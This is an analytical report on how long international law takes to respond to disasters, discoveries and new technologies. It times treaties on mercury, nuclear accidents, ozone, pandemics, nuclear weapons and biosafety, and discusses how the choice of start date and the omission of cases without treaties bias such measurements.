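# How fast international law adapts after technological and financial shocks

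## Shocks, legal responses and how to time them

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another. No parliament can legislate for the whole world, so when a disaster, a bank failure or a new technology exposes a gap in the existing rules, states have to close it by agreement. They can write a new treaty, add a further agreement to an old one, settle for non-binding standards or reinterpret old rules. They can also leave a treaty that no longer suits them. Some of these responses take a few years, while others have taken more than half a century.

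Forecasters care about the time between a shock and the legal response because past waits are among the few things they can measure in advance. To estimate the probability that a binding agreement on artificial intelligence will exist by 2035, for example, they would usually start with a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, and look at how long those cases took. *When law finally arrives, technology already moved on* (Kulesza, 2026) takes a pessimistic view, in which harm, public pressure, drafting and ratification follow one another in a cycle, and digital technology changes before the cycle ends. That may well be right, but the claim compares the speed of law with the speed of technology, and finding out how slow law is requires measurement.

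### How states make the rules

The main instrument is the treaty, a written agreement between states under international law. Its title matters little. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, "agreement" and "treaty" can be interchangeable, while "convention" now usually means a formal treaty open to a large number of states. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which states concluded in 1969 and the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office printed in 1980, sets out the procedure.

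Delegates first negotiate a text and adopt it, which at an international conference takes two-thirds of the states present and voting unless they choose another rule. Governments then sign. If the treaty requires ratification, signing only obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. By ratifying, usually after approval at home, the state formally consents to be bound. The treaty starts to bind the states that have ratified it when it enters into force. The text normally sets the condition for this, often a minimum number of ratifications. Otherwise, the default is that every negotiating state must have consented to be bound. States in a hurry can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force.

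Amending a treaty repeats much of this process. An amendment binds only the parties that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise, so the old and new texts can apply to different states at the same time. States can plan for change by adopting a framework convention that sets up institutions and general aims, then adding specific duties in a later protocol. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, this design makes treaty-making simpler and faster; its example is the ozone layer, where a protocol followed a convention after two years. The parties can also change a treaty's meaning without amending its text, because the 1969 rules require interpreters to take account of later agreements among the parties and of their consistent practice.

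Some international law develops without a treaty. The International Law Commission is a UN body of legal experts. Under its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), a rule of custom exists when states generally follow a practice and do so out of a sense of legal right or obligation. The practice need not have lasted any minimum time. A state that objects clearly and persistently while the rule is forming is not bound by it.

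Governments or regulators can also agree to follow non-binding standards, such as codes, guidelines and declarations. These are often the first step when states cannot agree that they need a treaty. Kummer Peiry (2021), in *Experiences from Environmental Treaty Negotiations*, gives the example of trade in hazardous chemicals. A 1985 code on pesticides and a 1987 set of guidelines were meant to help countries manage the substances, not to prepare a treaty, but they became the basis of the binding Rotterdam Convention of 1998.

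### Why the need for consent slows change

A treaty binds only the states that have agreed to it. Because states must also consent to any change, Krisch (2021) calls the consent requirement "a powerful force for the status quo" in *The Dynamics of International Law Redux*.

Treaties are delayed during both negotiation and ratification. For the rules to matter, negotiators need the participation of the states whose conduct causes the problem. Those states can stay out without legal penalty, so they have a great deal of influence over the treaty's content and the pace of negotiations. Each government then ratifies on its own domestic timetable, and the treaty does not take effect until enough of them have done so. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, for example, entered into force on 27 January 1980, more than ten years after states had agreed its text.

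Krisch argues more broadly, however, that international law changes often and quickly in many areas, even though its formal procedures suggest that it should hardly change. In the early 1990s, most observers saw no basis in customary law for prosecuting individuals over crimes in internal armed conflicts. By the late 1990s this view had changed, after the UN Security Council adopted a statute for the Rwanda tribunal and the Yugoslavia tribunal ruled in the Tadić case. The new rule gained wide recognition even though several important states continued to resist it. A study that times only treaties would miss this kind of change. Krisch offers a few cases and a set of conjectures, which is enough to show that fast change happens but not how often.

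### Five dates and four intervals

Comparing cases as different as a banking standard and a mercury treaty requires the same dates for each. The first is the *shock*, a dated event such as an accident, discovery, crisis, court case or new technology that exposes a gap or fault in existing international rules. The others are the formal *mandate* to negotiate, the *agreed text*, *entry into force*, and *implementation*, when the states that matter most apply the rules in practice. The intervals between these dates are, in order, the response time, negotiation time, entry-into-force time and implementation time. Non-binding standards never enter into force, so their implementation time runs from adoption.

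The Minamata Convention on Mercury shows how uneven the four can be. Minamata is a Japanese coastal city where a chemical plant discharged methylmercury into the sea, and people who ate the local seafood suffered severe nerve damage. On 1 May 1956 the city's public health centre received a report of a patient with an unexplained brain disorder. *Fifty Years of Minamata Disease, Origin of Japan's Environmental Problems* (2006), from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, treats that report as the first official recognition of the disease. The later dates come from the Minamata Convention's chronology and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *5th Session of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Mercury (INC 5)* (2013), which covers the final talks.

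| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Shock, 1 May 1956 | Mandate, 20 February 2009 | 52.8 years |
| Negotiation time | Mandate, 20 February 2009 | Agreed text, 19 January 2013 | 3.9 years |
| Entry-into-force time | Agreed text, 19 January 2013 | Entry into force, 16 August 2017 | 4.6 years |
| Implementation time | Entry into force, 16 August 2017 | Not complete | More than 9 years so far |

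So the treaty took about 61 years from the shock and about eight and a half from the mandate.

Most of the 61 years passed before any international body took up the question. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which eventually hosted the talks, did not exist until 1972. Its Governing Council ordered a global assessment of mercury in 2001, and in 2003 it found enough evidence of worldwide harm to justify international action. Norway and Switzerland proposed a treaty that year. Other governments opposed one, and according to Kummer Peiry, the compromise was a programme of technical assistance. Switzerland tried again in 2007 with The Gambia, Iceland and Senegal, and got a "two-track" decision to strengthen voluntary measures and have a working group study the legal options. The Council did not order negotiations until 2009, when it concluded that voluntary action had fallen short.

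The negotiation was quick. Its committee met five times between June 2010 and January 2013, for 28 days in all. Delegates finished a month before the mandate's deadline of February 2013, which suggests that the length of a negotiation partly depends on the deadline states set themselves. The text can be dated to January 2013, when delegates settled it, or to 10 October, when they formally adopted it. Using the later date lengthens the negotiation by nearly nine months and shortens the next interval by the same amount, so the total is unchanged.

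The Minamata Convention on Mercury was to enter into force ninety days after its fiftieth ratification, which came on 18 May 2017. The United States joined within a month of adoption, the first country to do so according to UNEP's *Global Treaty on Mercury Pollution Gets Boost from United States* (2013). Yang (2015), in *Mercury and the Future of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, attributes this largely to the country needing no new legislation, which let the government join by executive agreement after decades of failing to adopt environmental treaties. Others took far longer. Australia signed in October 2013 and ratified in December 2021. Angola signed the same month as Australia but has no ratification listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Minamata Convention on Mercury*.

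Implementation dates vary by obligation. Under UNEP's *Minamata Convention on Mercury* (2013), a party must ban new mercury mines at once but may keep existing ones open for up to fifteen years, which for the first parties means until 2032. It has five years to require the best available techniques at new sources of emissions and ten years to act on existing sources, so the first parties' deadlines were set at 2022 and 2027. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *6th Meeting of the Conference of the Parties to the Minamata Convention* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the parties agreed to phase out mercury dental fillings by 2034 and left the first evaluation of whether the treaty works to their next meeting. They set no end date for using mercury to make vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic, which the Council of the EU's *Sixth meeting of the Conference of the Parties (COP6)*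 (2025) attributes to persistent Chinese opposition.

The drafters made later changes easier. An amendment to the main text needs ratification by three-quarters of the parties, but a change to an annex, which lists products and phase-out dates, takes effect after a year for every party that hasn't opted out in writing. China opted out of one such change, which the UN circulated in September 2022. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, China withdrew its refusal in November 2024, about thirteen months after the change took effect for the others.

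### Where to start the clock

The mandate, the text and the entry into force each leave a document with a date on it. The shock is a judgment, and the mercury case allows several, all of them defensible. Counting to the same day in August 2017 gives:

| Start date | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|
| May 1956: first official report of the disease | 61.3 |
| November 1959: Japan's government should have recognised the likely cause | 57.8 |
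| September 1968: Japan's government names the cause and the companies | 48.9 |
| February 2001: UNEP orders a global assessment | 16.5 |
| February 2003: UNEP finds significant harm worldwide | 14.5 |
| February 2009: UNEP gives the mandate | 8.5 |

These numbers differ by a factor of seven because of a choice the person counting makes before looking at any negotiation, not because of a disagreement about the diplomacy.

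On a strict reading of "shock", 2003 is arguably a better starting date than 1956, though 1956 is an obvious choice because the treaty is named after Minamata. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Diplomatic Conference of Plenipotentiaries on the Minamata Convention on Mercury* (2013) starts in 1956 and says that scientists identified the mercury discharge as the cause of the poisoning that year. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, however, the cause was unknown in 1956, researchers and the company disputed it for years, and the government announced its conclusion only in 1968. More fundamentally, a poisoning in one Japanese bay does not plainly expose a gap in *international* law. Mercury became an international problem once governments accepted that it travels around the globe, which UNEP gives as a key reason for acting. The 61 years counted from 1956 are therefore an upper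 bound on the response time.

Many shocks are harder to date than this one because they don't begin on a particular day. Kummer Peiry points out that climate change and ozone depletion built up over many years and went widely unrecognised for decades. New technologies also tend to arrive gradually. An analyst who picks the start date in hindsight will be tempted to choose the event that the eventual treaty made famous. Forecasters don't have that information, so a usable start date is one that an observer could have identified at the time.

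It also has to match the question. Eight and a half years is a sensible figure for someone who already has a mandate, but it is badly misleading for someone asking just after a disaster, because it leaves out the time needed to get the mandate, which in this case was 86 per cent of the total.

### The treaties that are missing from the list

Even an analyst who avoids all these traps will underestimate the response time by averaging only over shocks that led to treaties. Suppose ten shocks occur in the same year. Four lead to treaties, after four, six, eight and ten years, and the other six have produced none after twenty. The average for the four treaties is seven years, but the median for all ten shocks is more than twenty.

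A list of concluded treaties compiled in 2008 would have left out mercury, although 52 years had passed since Minamata. The bias is strongest for recent shocks, because only a quick treaty could already have dealt with a shock from 2018, so only quick treaties are counted.

Unfinished cases are easy to find. The 1986 convention on treaties with international organisations is still not in force, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection. In April 2026, Kulesza described the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, as "far from entering into force". Talks on a plastics treaty broke up in August 2025 without a text. Statisticians call such cases right-censored and have standard methods for including them, which treat the time elapsed so far as a minimum duration.

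Those methods cover only cases the analyst has already identified. A treaty that lacks ratifications has a text and a stalled negotiation has a mandate, but a shock after which no government proposed anything leaves hardly any diplomatic record. Analysts are therefore least likely to find the slowest responses.

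## New treaties after disasters and scientific discoveries

All four shocks in this section led to at least an agreed text, so as a group they probably make international law look faster than it is. Even among these, the time from the shock to a treaty entering into force ranged from six months for the Chernobyl accident to almost twenty-five years for the bombing of Hiroshima.

### Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn other countries. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radioactivity that their own reactors had not released, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. No general treaty required a state to tell its neighbours about such a release, and none set out how countries should send each other help.

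On 5 May 1986 the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international early-warning system. A week later the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) commissioned drafts of two conventions, one on early notification and one on assistance, for a response time of 25 days from the Chernobyl accident. Experts from more than sixty countries wrote both texts between 21 July and 15 August, and the agency's member states adopted them on 26 September. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states, which it received on the day of adoption, and it entered into force on 27 October, according to the IAEA's introduction to the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The assistance convention entered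 into force on 26 February 1987, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*.

The experts could work this fast partly because they had earlier IAEA guidelines to draw on. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the IAEA had asked specialists to study both problems. Governments were not ready for binding rules and settled for two sets of guidelines. The first, dated January 1984, covered emergency assistance, and the second, dated January 1985, covered which events to report and how to exchange information across borders. Measured from Three Mile Island, entry into force took seven and a half years rather than six months.

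The conventions also required little of their parties. A party must report a nuclear accident if the release could cross a border and have "radiological safety significance" for another state, but the drafters set no numerical threshold. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would do so. Each party decides whether it can assist another and on what terms. Neither convention makes a state pay for damage its accident causes abroad. The Soviet Union ratified both in December 1986 and the United States in September 1988. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties to the notification treaty.

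Most importantly, neither convention set a safety standard for building or running reactors, arguably the gap that the accident had exposed. The IAEA had such standards, but they were only recommendations, and governments with nuclear industries wanted safety to remain a national responsibility. The IAEA's members did not ask for a safety treaty until September 1991. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it entered into force on 24 October 1996, ten and a half years after Chernobyl. Its parties accept general principles and review one another's national reports, but there is no penalty for a poor report. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required safety upgrades at existing plants. In 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead. There are still no detailed, binding worldwide safety standards.

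### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields life on the ground from most of that light. This was a prediction, as nobody had yet measured an ozone loss that they could attribute to CFCs.

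International bodies took seven years to reach a mandate for a convention. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and a few other countries also acted. Kummer Peiry recounts that experts convened by UNEP agreed on a World Plan of Action in 1977, and that a new committee let countries share their research. In 1981 UNEP's Montevideo Programme on environmental law made the ozone layer one of its three priorities, and the Governing Council set up a group to draft the convention.

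That group took almost four years to produce only a framework, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which states adopted on 22 March 1985. It commits parties to cooperate on research and exchange information, but it does not limit any chemical. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted others to copy their bans on sprays. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its own manufacturers little because they had capacity to spare. Delegates could not settle this, so they asked UNEP to resume the talks and aim for a protocol in 1987.

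The Vienna Convention was eight weeks old when, on 16 May 1985, three scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40 per cent. Popular histories tend to put the discovery before both ozone treaties, as does the United Nations handbook on the convention (2018). The ozone hole could have influenced only the later Montreal Protocol, and its role there is uncertain. Nobody had proved its cause when the talks resumed in December 1986, and Richard Benedick, who led the US delegation, later played down its effect on them. It very probably influenced the governments behind the negotiators, but industry's position had also changed. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had come out in favour of international limits a few months before the talks resumed.

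States adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. It required ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so it could not take effect without the major consumers. Industrial countries had to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989 and halve it by the late 1990s. Developing countries with low consumption got ten more years. The first binding limit came 14 and a half years after the 1974 warning and less than four years after the Antarctic report.

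### Tightening the ozone limits without new ratifications

Halving CFC use would not have saved the ozone layer, as scientists pointed out almost immediately. Going further would normally have required an amendment and a new round of ratifications. The drafters in Montreal had foreseen this problem and created a faster procedure, called an adjustment, for chemicals already under control.

Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol, in the copy from METI, Japan's trade ministry, lets the parties adjust the figure for how much ozone a listed substance destroys, or cut its production and consumption further. The secretariat must send out a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority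 of the others. The decision binds all parties, including any that voted against it. According to the text in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, the decision takes effect six months after the UN circulates it unless the parties choose another date.

Under this arrangement, each state consents to adjustments once, in advance, by joining the protocol. A government that cannot accept an adjustment has to give notice and leave the treaty altogether, which is a much more drastic step than declining to ratify.

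The parties used both procedures at their Copenhagen meeting in November 1992, which allows a direct comparison. They used adjustments to move the end of CFC production in industrial countries forward from 2000 to January 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* confirms that the Copenhagen adjustments bound all parties. The adjustments took effect in September 1993, ten months after the meeting. The parties used an amendment to extend controls to new substances, including the pesticide methyl bromide. It entered into force in June 1994, and only for the countries that had ratified it. China ratified it in 2003. The adjustments of December 1995 took effect faster than those of 1992. Most of them applied to all parties from 5 August 1996, eight months after the vote, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

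The Montreal Protocol's faster adjustment procedure applies only to chemicals already listed in the treaty. When the parties decided in October 2016 to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, they therefore needed a full amendment. It entered into force in January 2019, and the United States ratified it in 2022.

### Covid-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The binding rules at the time were the International Health Regulations, which WHO's members had last rewritten in 2005 after the SARS outbreak. The regulations required states to report dangerous outbreaks, but had no workable rules for sharing vaccines and no committee to follow up on implementation. Governments decided to amend the regulations and to write a new treaty.

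Article 21 of the WHO constitution lets the organization's annual assembly adopt regulations that bind every member that does not object by a deadline. Treaties adopted under Article 19 bind only the members that ratify them.

Countries amended the International Health Regulations first. In January 2022 the United States proposed a broad set of changes, but that May the World Health Assembly agreed on only a small one. This cut the wait before future amendments take effect from 24 months to 12, and the time for objections from 18 months to 10. The assembly also invited further proposals and received more than 300. It then adopted a modest set of amendments on 1 June 2024, which added a new top alert level called a "pandemic emergency", a committee on implementation and a mechanism to coordinate existing funds. States had until 19 July 2025 to object, according to the South Centre (2025),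 an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, less than sixteen months after adoption, without needing a set number of ratifications.

Eleven states, including the United States, Germany, Brazil and Canada, rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations. Seven of them gave a procedural reason, saying that their constitutions require parliament to approve new international obligations and that ten months was too short for this. Germany, one of the seven, needs a ratifying law even for amendments of this kind, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*. An opt-out procedure avoids delays caused by government inertia, but it can't remove a domestic vote that a constitution requires. By shortening the deadline, the assembly may have pushed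 some willing states into formal rejection.

The Pandemic Agreement took longer. The World Health Assembly's *The World Together* (2021), a decision of 1 December 2021, set up a negotiating body with a deadline of the May 2024 assembly. Members missed that deadline and extended it by a year. Negotiators finished on 16 April 2025, after thirteen formal rounds, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*. A committee approved the text by 124 votes to 0, with 11 abstentions, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025), and the full assembly adopted it by consensus on 20 May.

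States cannot yet sign the WHO pandemic agreement because its negotiators left the hardest subject to an annex, and Article 31 allows signature only after the World Health Assembly has adopted that annex (WHO, 2025). The agreement then needs sixty ratifications to enter into force. The ozone negotiators also postponed their main dispute, but they let states sign and ratify the Vienna Convention in the meantime. If another pandemic begins before the pandemic agreement is in force, the resolution that adopted it only urges states to apply the agreement's provisions voluntarily.

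Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies develop from them. Since July 2025 delegates have disagreed about who controls the material and when the duty to share benefits begins. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two competing designs. The African group wants countries or regions to keep the samples and data and to grant access through a network that WHO coordinates. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several kinds of access.

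Contracts are the other point of dispute. In December 2025 more than eighty states, mostly developing countries, proposed model contracts that would bind users from the start. The EU and other industrial countries replied that blanket obligations at the earliest stage of research would slow it down and drive companies to get their data elsewhere. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Pakistan's delegate answered this last point at the November 2026 talks, arguing that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access. The two sides disagree about the value of early access and who should pay for it, and better drafting alone won't settle that.

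The annex to the WHO pandemic agreement was due in May 2026, but on 22 May the assembly gave negotiators another year. The September round ended without consensus, and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, cites delegations that saw no reason to rush. The ninth round also ended without agreement, on 13 November, though its Brazilian co-chair spoke of considerable progress on access and benefits. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) lists further rounds for January, February and March, before the new deadline of May 2027.

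Even if the negotiators meet the deadline, countries must still ratify the Pandemic Agreement. The best comparison is WHO's 2003 tobacco convention, the only earlier treaty under Article 19 of its constitution, which needed forty ratifications and entered into force after 21 months. At that pace the Pandemic Agreement would enter into force in early 2029, nine years after the emergency declaration, but it needs twenty more ratifications than the tobacco convention did.

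### Nuclear weapons

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. On 24 January 1946, less than six months after the bombings, the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution, which created a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons.

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect everything else. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb and destroying all existing stocks before any talks on control, and keeping the veto. The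 commission backed the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The talks continued until the commission gave up in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Hiroshima, though a huge shock, achieved little because it gave governments a reason to want the bomb as well as a reason to ban it. A duty to report reactor accidents causes a government some embarrassment, and CFC makers could sell substitutes, but a nuclear ban would have affected the balance of military power between two states that were becoming enemies. The order of steps therefore mattered greatly, and each side could reasonably refuse the other's plan. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its bomb programme while the Americans still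 had their weapons. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed with no means of checking whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb in secret.

Some historians put more weight on bad diplomacy, because Baruch had hardened an earlier, milder American plan by insisting on sanctions that could not be vetoed. A softer offer might have kept the talks going longer. But Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and it seems unlikely that any wording would have made him stop it.

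Negotiators agreed on a nuclear test ban in 1963 after leaving underground tests out of it. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll spread fallout over Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and a campaign against testing followed. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks on a test ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958. The talks stalled over inspections, because an underground test can look like an earthquake. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven visits a year to suspicious sites, and the Soviet side offered three at most. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and in the summer of 1963 they dropped underground tests from the draft. That removed the need for inspectors, since each side could detect explosions in the air, under water or in space with its own instruments. Negotiators in Moscow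 then completed the treaty in ten days, from 15 to 25 July 1963, and it entered into force on 10 October.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was possible for a similar reason, since it did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to give up any weapons. Both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and China's first test in October 1964 made this more urgent. The General Assembly called for a treaty in November 1965. The main obstacle was an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet, which the Soviet Union saw as a route to a West German bomb. After the United States dropped the plan, the two governments submitted identical drafts in August 1967. The General Assembly endorsed the final text on 12 June 1968, and the treaty opened for signature on 1 July and entered into force on 5 March 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA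 inspections. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them in return for promising to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

That date came 24.6 years after the bombing of Hiroshima, but negotiating the treaty took only two and a half of those years. The aim of the 1946 resolution has not been achieved. A treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright has been in force since January 2021, but no state that has them has joined.

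### Dates for the four cases

The table measures the test ban from the 1954 fallout, since few people in 1945 saw testing as a separate problem. The implementation column is the most debatable. It gives the month the United States became a party to the accident conventions and, for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the month Japan ratified, a year after West Germany and Italy. The two superpowers had most wanted to bind these three countries.

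| Instrument | Shock | Mandate | Agreed text | Entry into force | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early notification convention | 26 Apr 1986 | 21 May 1986 | 26 Sep 1986 | 27 Oct 1986 | Oct 1988 |
| Assistance convention | 26 Apr 1986 | 21 May 1986 | 26 Sep 1986 | 26 Feb 1987 | Oct 1988 |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 26 Apr 1986 | Sep 1991 | 17 Jun 1994 | 24 Oct 1996 | Apr 1999 (first review meeting) |
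| Vienna Convention (ozone) | Jun 1974 | May 1981 | 22 Mar 1985 | 22 Sep 1988 | No limits to apply |
| Montreal Protocol | Jun 1974 | 22 Mar 1985 | 16 Sep 1987 | 1 Jan 1989 | Jul 1989 (freeze); Jan 1996 (CFC phase-out in industrial countries) |
| Amended health regulations | 30 Jan 2020 | May 2022 | 1 Jun 2024 | 19 Sep 2025 | Under way |
| Pandemic Agreement | 30 Jan 2020 | 1 Dec 2021 | 20 May 2025, without its annex | Not yet | Not yet |
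| Partial test ban | 1 Mar 1954 | 31 Oct 1958 | 25 Jul 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 6 Aug 1945 | 19 Nov 1965 (a mandate of 24 Jan 1946 failed) | 12 Jun 1968 | 5 Mar 1970 | Jun 1976 |

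## Biosafety protocols after genetic engineering

Genetic engineering had caused no known disaster when governments began writing a treaty on it. They worried that modified plants, animals and microbes might harm wild species and human health once companies began shipping them abroad. The resulting treaty, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, entered into force on 11 September 2003, a little over nine years after the first genetically modified food went on sale and almost thirty years after the laboratory discovery behind it.

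### From Asilomar to a clause in a treaty

In November 1973 the American biologists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer and their colleagues reported that they could join DNA from different sources, called recombinant DNA, and get bacteria to copy it. Some biologists feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume. They agreed to match safeguards to the estimated risk, from ordinary laboratory hygiene up to sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in June 1976 for the research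 it funded.

The guidelines came less than three years after the discovery, but they were national rules about laboratories. Nobody was exporting modified organisms in 1976, so there was no obvious need for international rules. UN agencies did not form an informal working group on biosafety until 1985, and the UN's industrial development agency issued a voluntary code on releasing organisms into the environment in 1992.

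The binding rules go back to a Malaysian proposal of November 1991, according to Veit Koester, a Danish lawyer who later chaired the protocol talks. His history of the talks appears in *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a 2003 collection from the Convention on Biological Diversity. When Malaysia made its proposal, governments had barely half a year left to negotiate the convention, a general treaty on conserving species and ecosystems. Malaysia wanted to require a country's consent before anyone introduced a modified organism there. In the final hours, it accepted weaker wording in return for US agreement that the convention's fund would work within a "democratic and transparent system of governance".

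The weaker wording became Article 19(3), which obliges the parties to consider whether they need a biosafety protocol and what it should contain. States agreed on a framework first and left specific duties for later, as they had with the ozone treaties a few years before. The United States signed the biodiversity convention in 1993 but has never ratified it.

### The mandate of 1995

On 18 May 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared Calgene's Flavr Savr, a tomato engineered to soften slowly, which became the first genetically modified whole food on sale. By then a panel of experts under the UN Environment Programme had already recommended a biosafety protocol, with only two members dissenting. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity postponed a decision at their first conference in late 1994. A second panel, which met in Cairo in May 1995, made no clear recommendation,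 and a larger group in Madrid that July mostly favoured a protocol but disagreed about its contents.

At Jakarta on 17 November 1995, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity set up a working group to write a biosafety protocol. They restricted the protocol to movements of organisms across borders, which left domestic farming and research to each government. They also narrowed the convention's term, "living modified organism", to organisms that result from modern biotechnology. A few countries fought successfully to avoid the more familiar "genetically modified organism", though Koester thinks a number of scientists would see hardly any difference between the two terms.

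### Six meetings and a collapse

The working group met six times between July 1996 and February 1999. At the first two meetings, delegates only listed possible elements of a protocol, and they had no draft text until the third, in October 1997. When the last meeting began in Cartagena, Colombia, 30 of the draft's 39 articles were still open, and the text contained about 500 pairs of square brackets, which negotiators put around disputed wording.

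The negotiators of the parent convention had gone into their last session with about 250 brackets around disputed text. They met ten times, for about 80 days, while the protocol's negotiators had met six times, for about 45 days, by the end of the Cartagena session. Koester gives several reasons why the biosafety talks made slower progress. The delegates built their text from governments' own proposals instead of a secretariat draft, and each government defended its own sentences. More governments took part, 138 at the end against 96 for the convention. The convention's negotiators also had to finish before the Rio summit of June 1992, whereas the delegates in Cartagena had no comparable deadline. These are a chairman's impressions of two negotiations, and Koester allows that the slower method may have made the protocol succeed in the end.

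With time running out, Koester presented a compromise text without brackets. Many delegations objected that it ignored their main concerns. Juan Mayr, Colombia's environment minister, then took over and cut the discussion down to ten negotiators, who spoke for five blocs:

- The Miami Group consisted of the United States, Canada, Australia, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, the main producers and exporters of modified crops. The United States was only an observer, because it was not a party to the convention.
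- The Like-Minded Group included most developing countries.
- The European Union spoke for its members, and the countries of Central and Eastern Europe formed their own group.
- The Compromise Group consisted of Switzerland, Japan, Mexico, Norway and South Korea. New Zealand and Singapore joined later.

The conference called to adopt the protocol opened on 22 February 1999 but could not finish, according to the chronology in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*. According to Mayr, all the blocs except the Miami Group had made concessions. The delegates suspended the conference instead of closing it, so they kept their mandate and their draft.

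### What they fought over and how they settled it

Trade in bulk grain was the hardest subject. Grain from thousands of farms mixes in silos and ships, so requiring consent for each modified variety would have forced exporters to keep harvests separate. The Miami Group wanted to exempt bulk commodities from the consent procedure, but the Like-Minded Group wanted them included, partly because farmers can plant grain bought as food. The final agreement mostly favored exporters. A country that approves a modified crop for its own market must tell the others within 15 days through an online database, the Biosafety Clearing-House, and importers then apply their own laws. Shipping documents need only state that a cargo "may contain" modified organisms and is not intended for planting. Delegates left further details to the parties, who agreed in 2006 that exporters must write "contains" if they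 have kept the variety separate and know what it is.

The blocs also disagreed about precaution, or whether a country may refuse an import when the science is uncertain. The Miami Group suspected that governments would use uncertainty as a pretext for protecting their farmers. The importers won this point in Articles 10 and 11 of the Cartagena Protocol, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not prevent a country from refusing an import to avoid possible harm.

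The Miami Group wanted a clause preserving existing rights under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while the EU feared that such a clause would make the protocol subordinate to trade rules. The negotiators put both positions in the preamble, which states that the protocol changes no existing rights or obligations, but that this does not subordinate it to other agreements. This left unresolved whether trade rules took precedence. When the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's delays in approving modified crops, a WTO panel ruled in 2006 that it did not have to take the protocol into account, because the complainants had not joined it.

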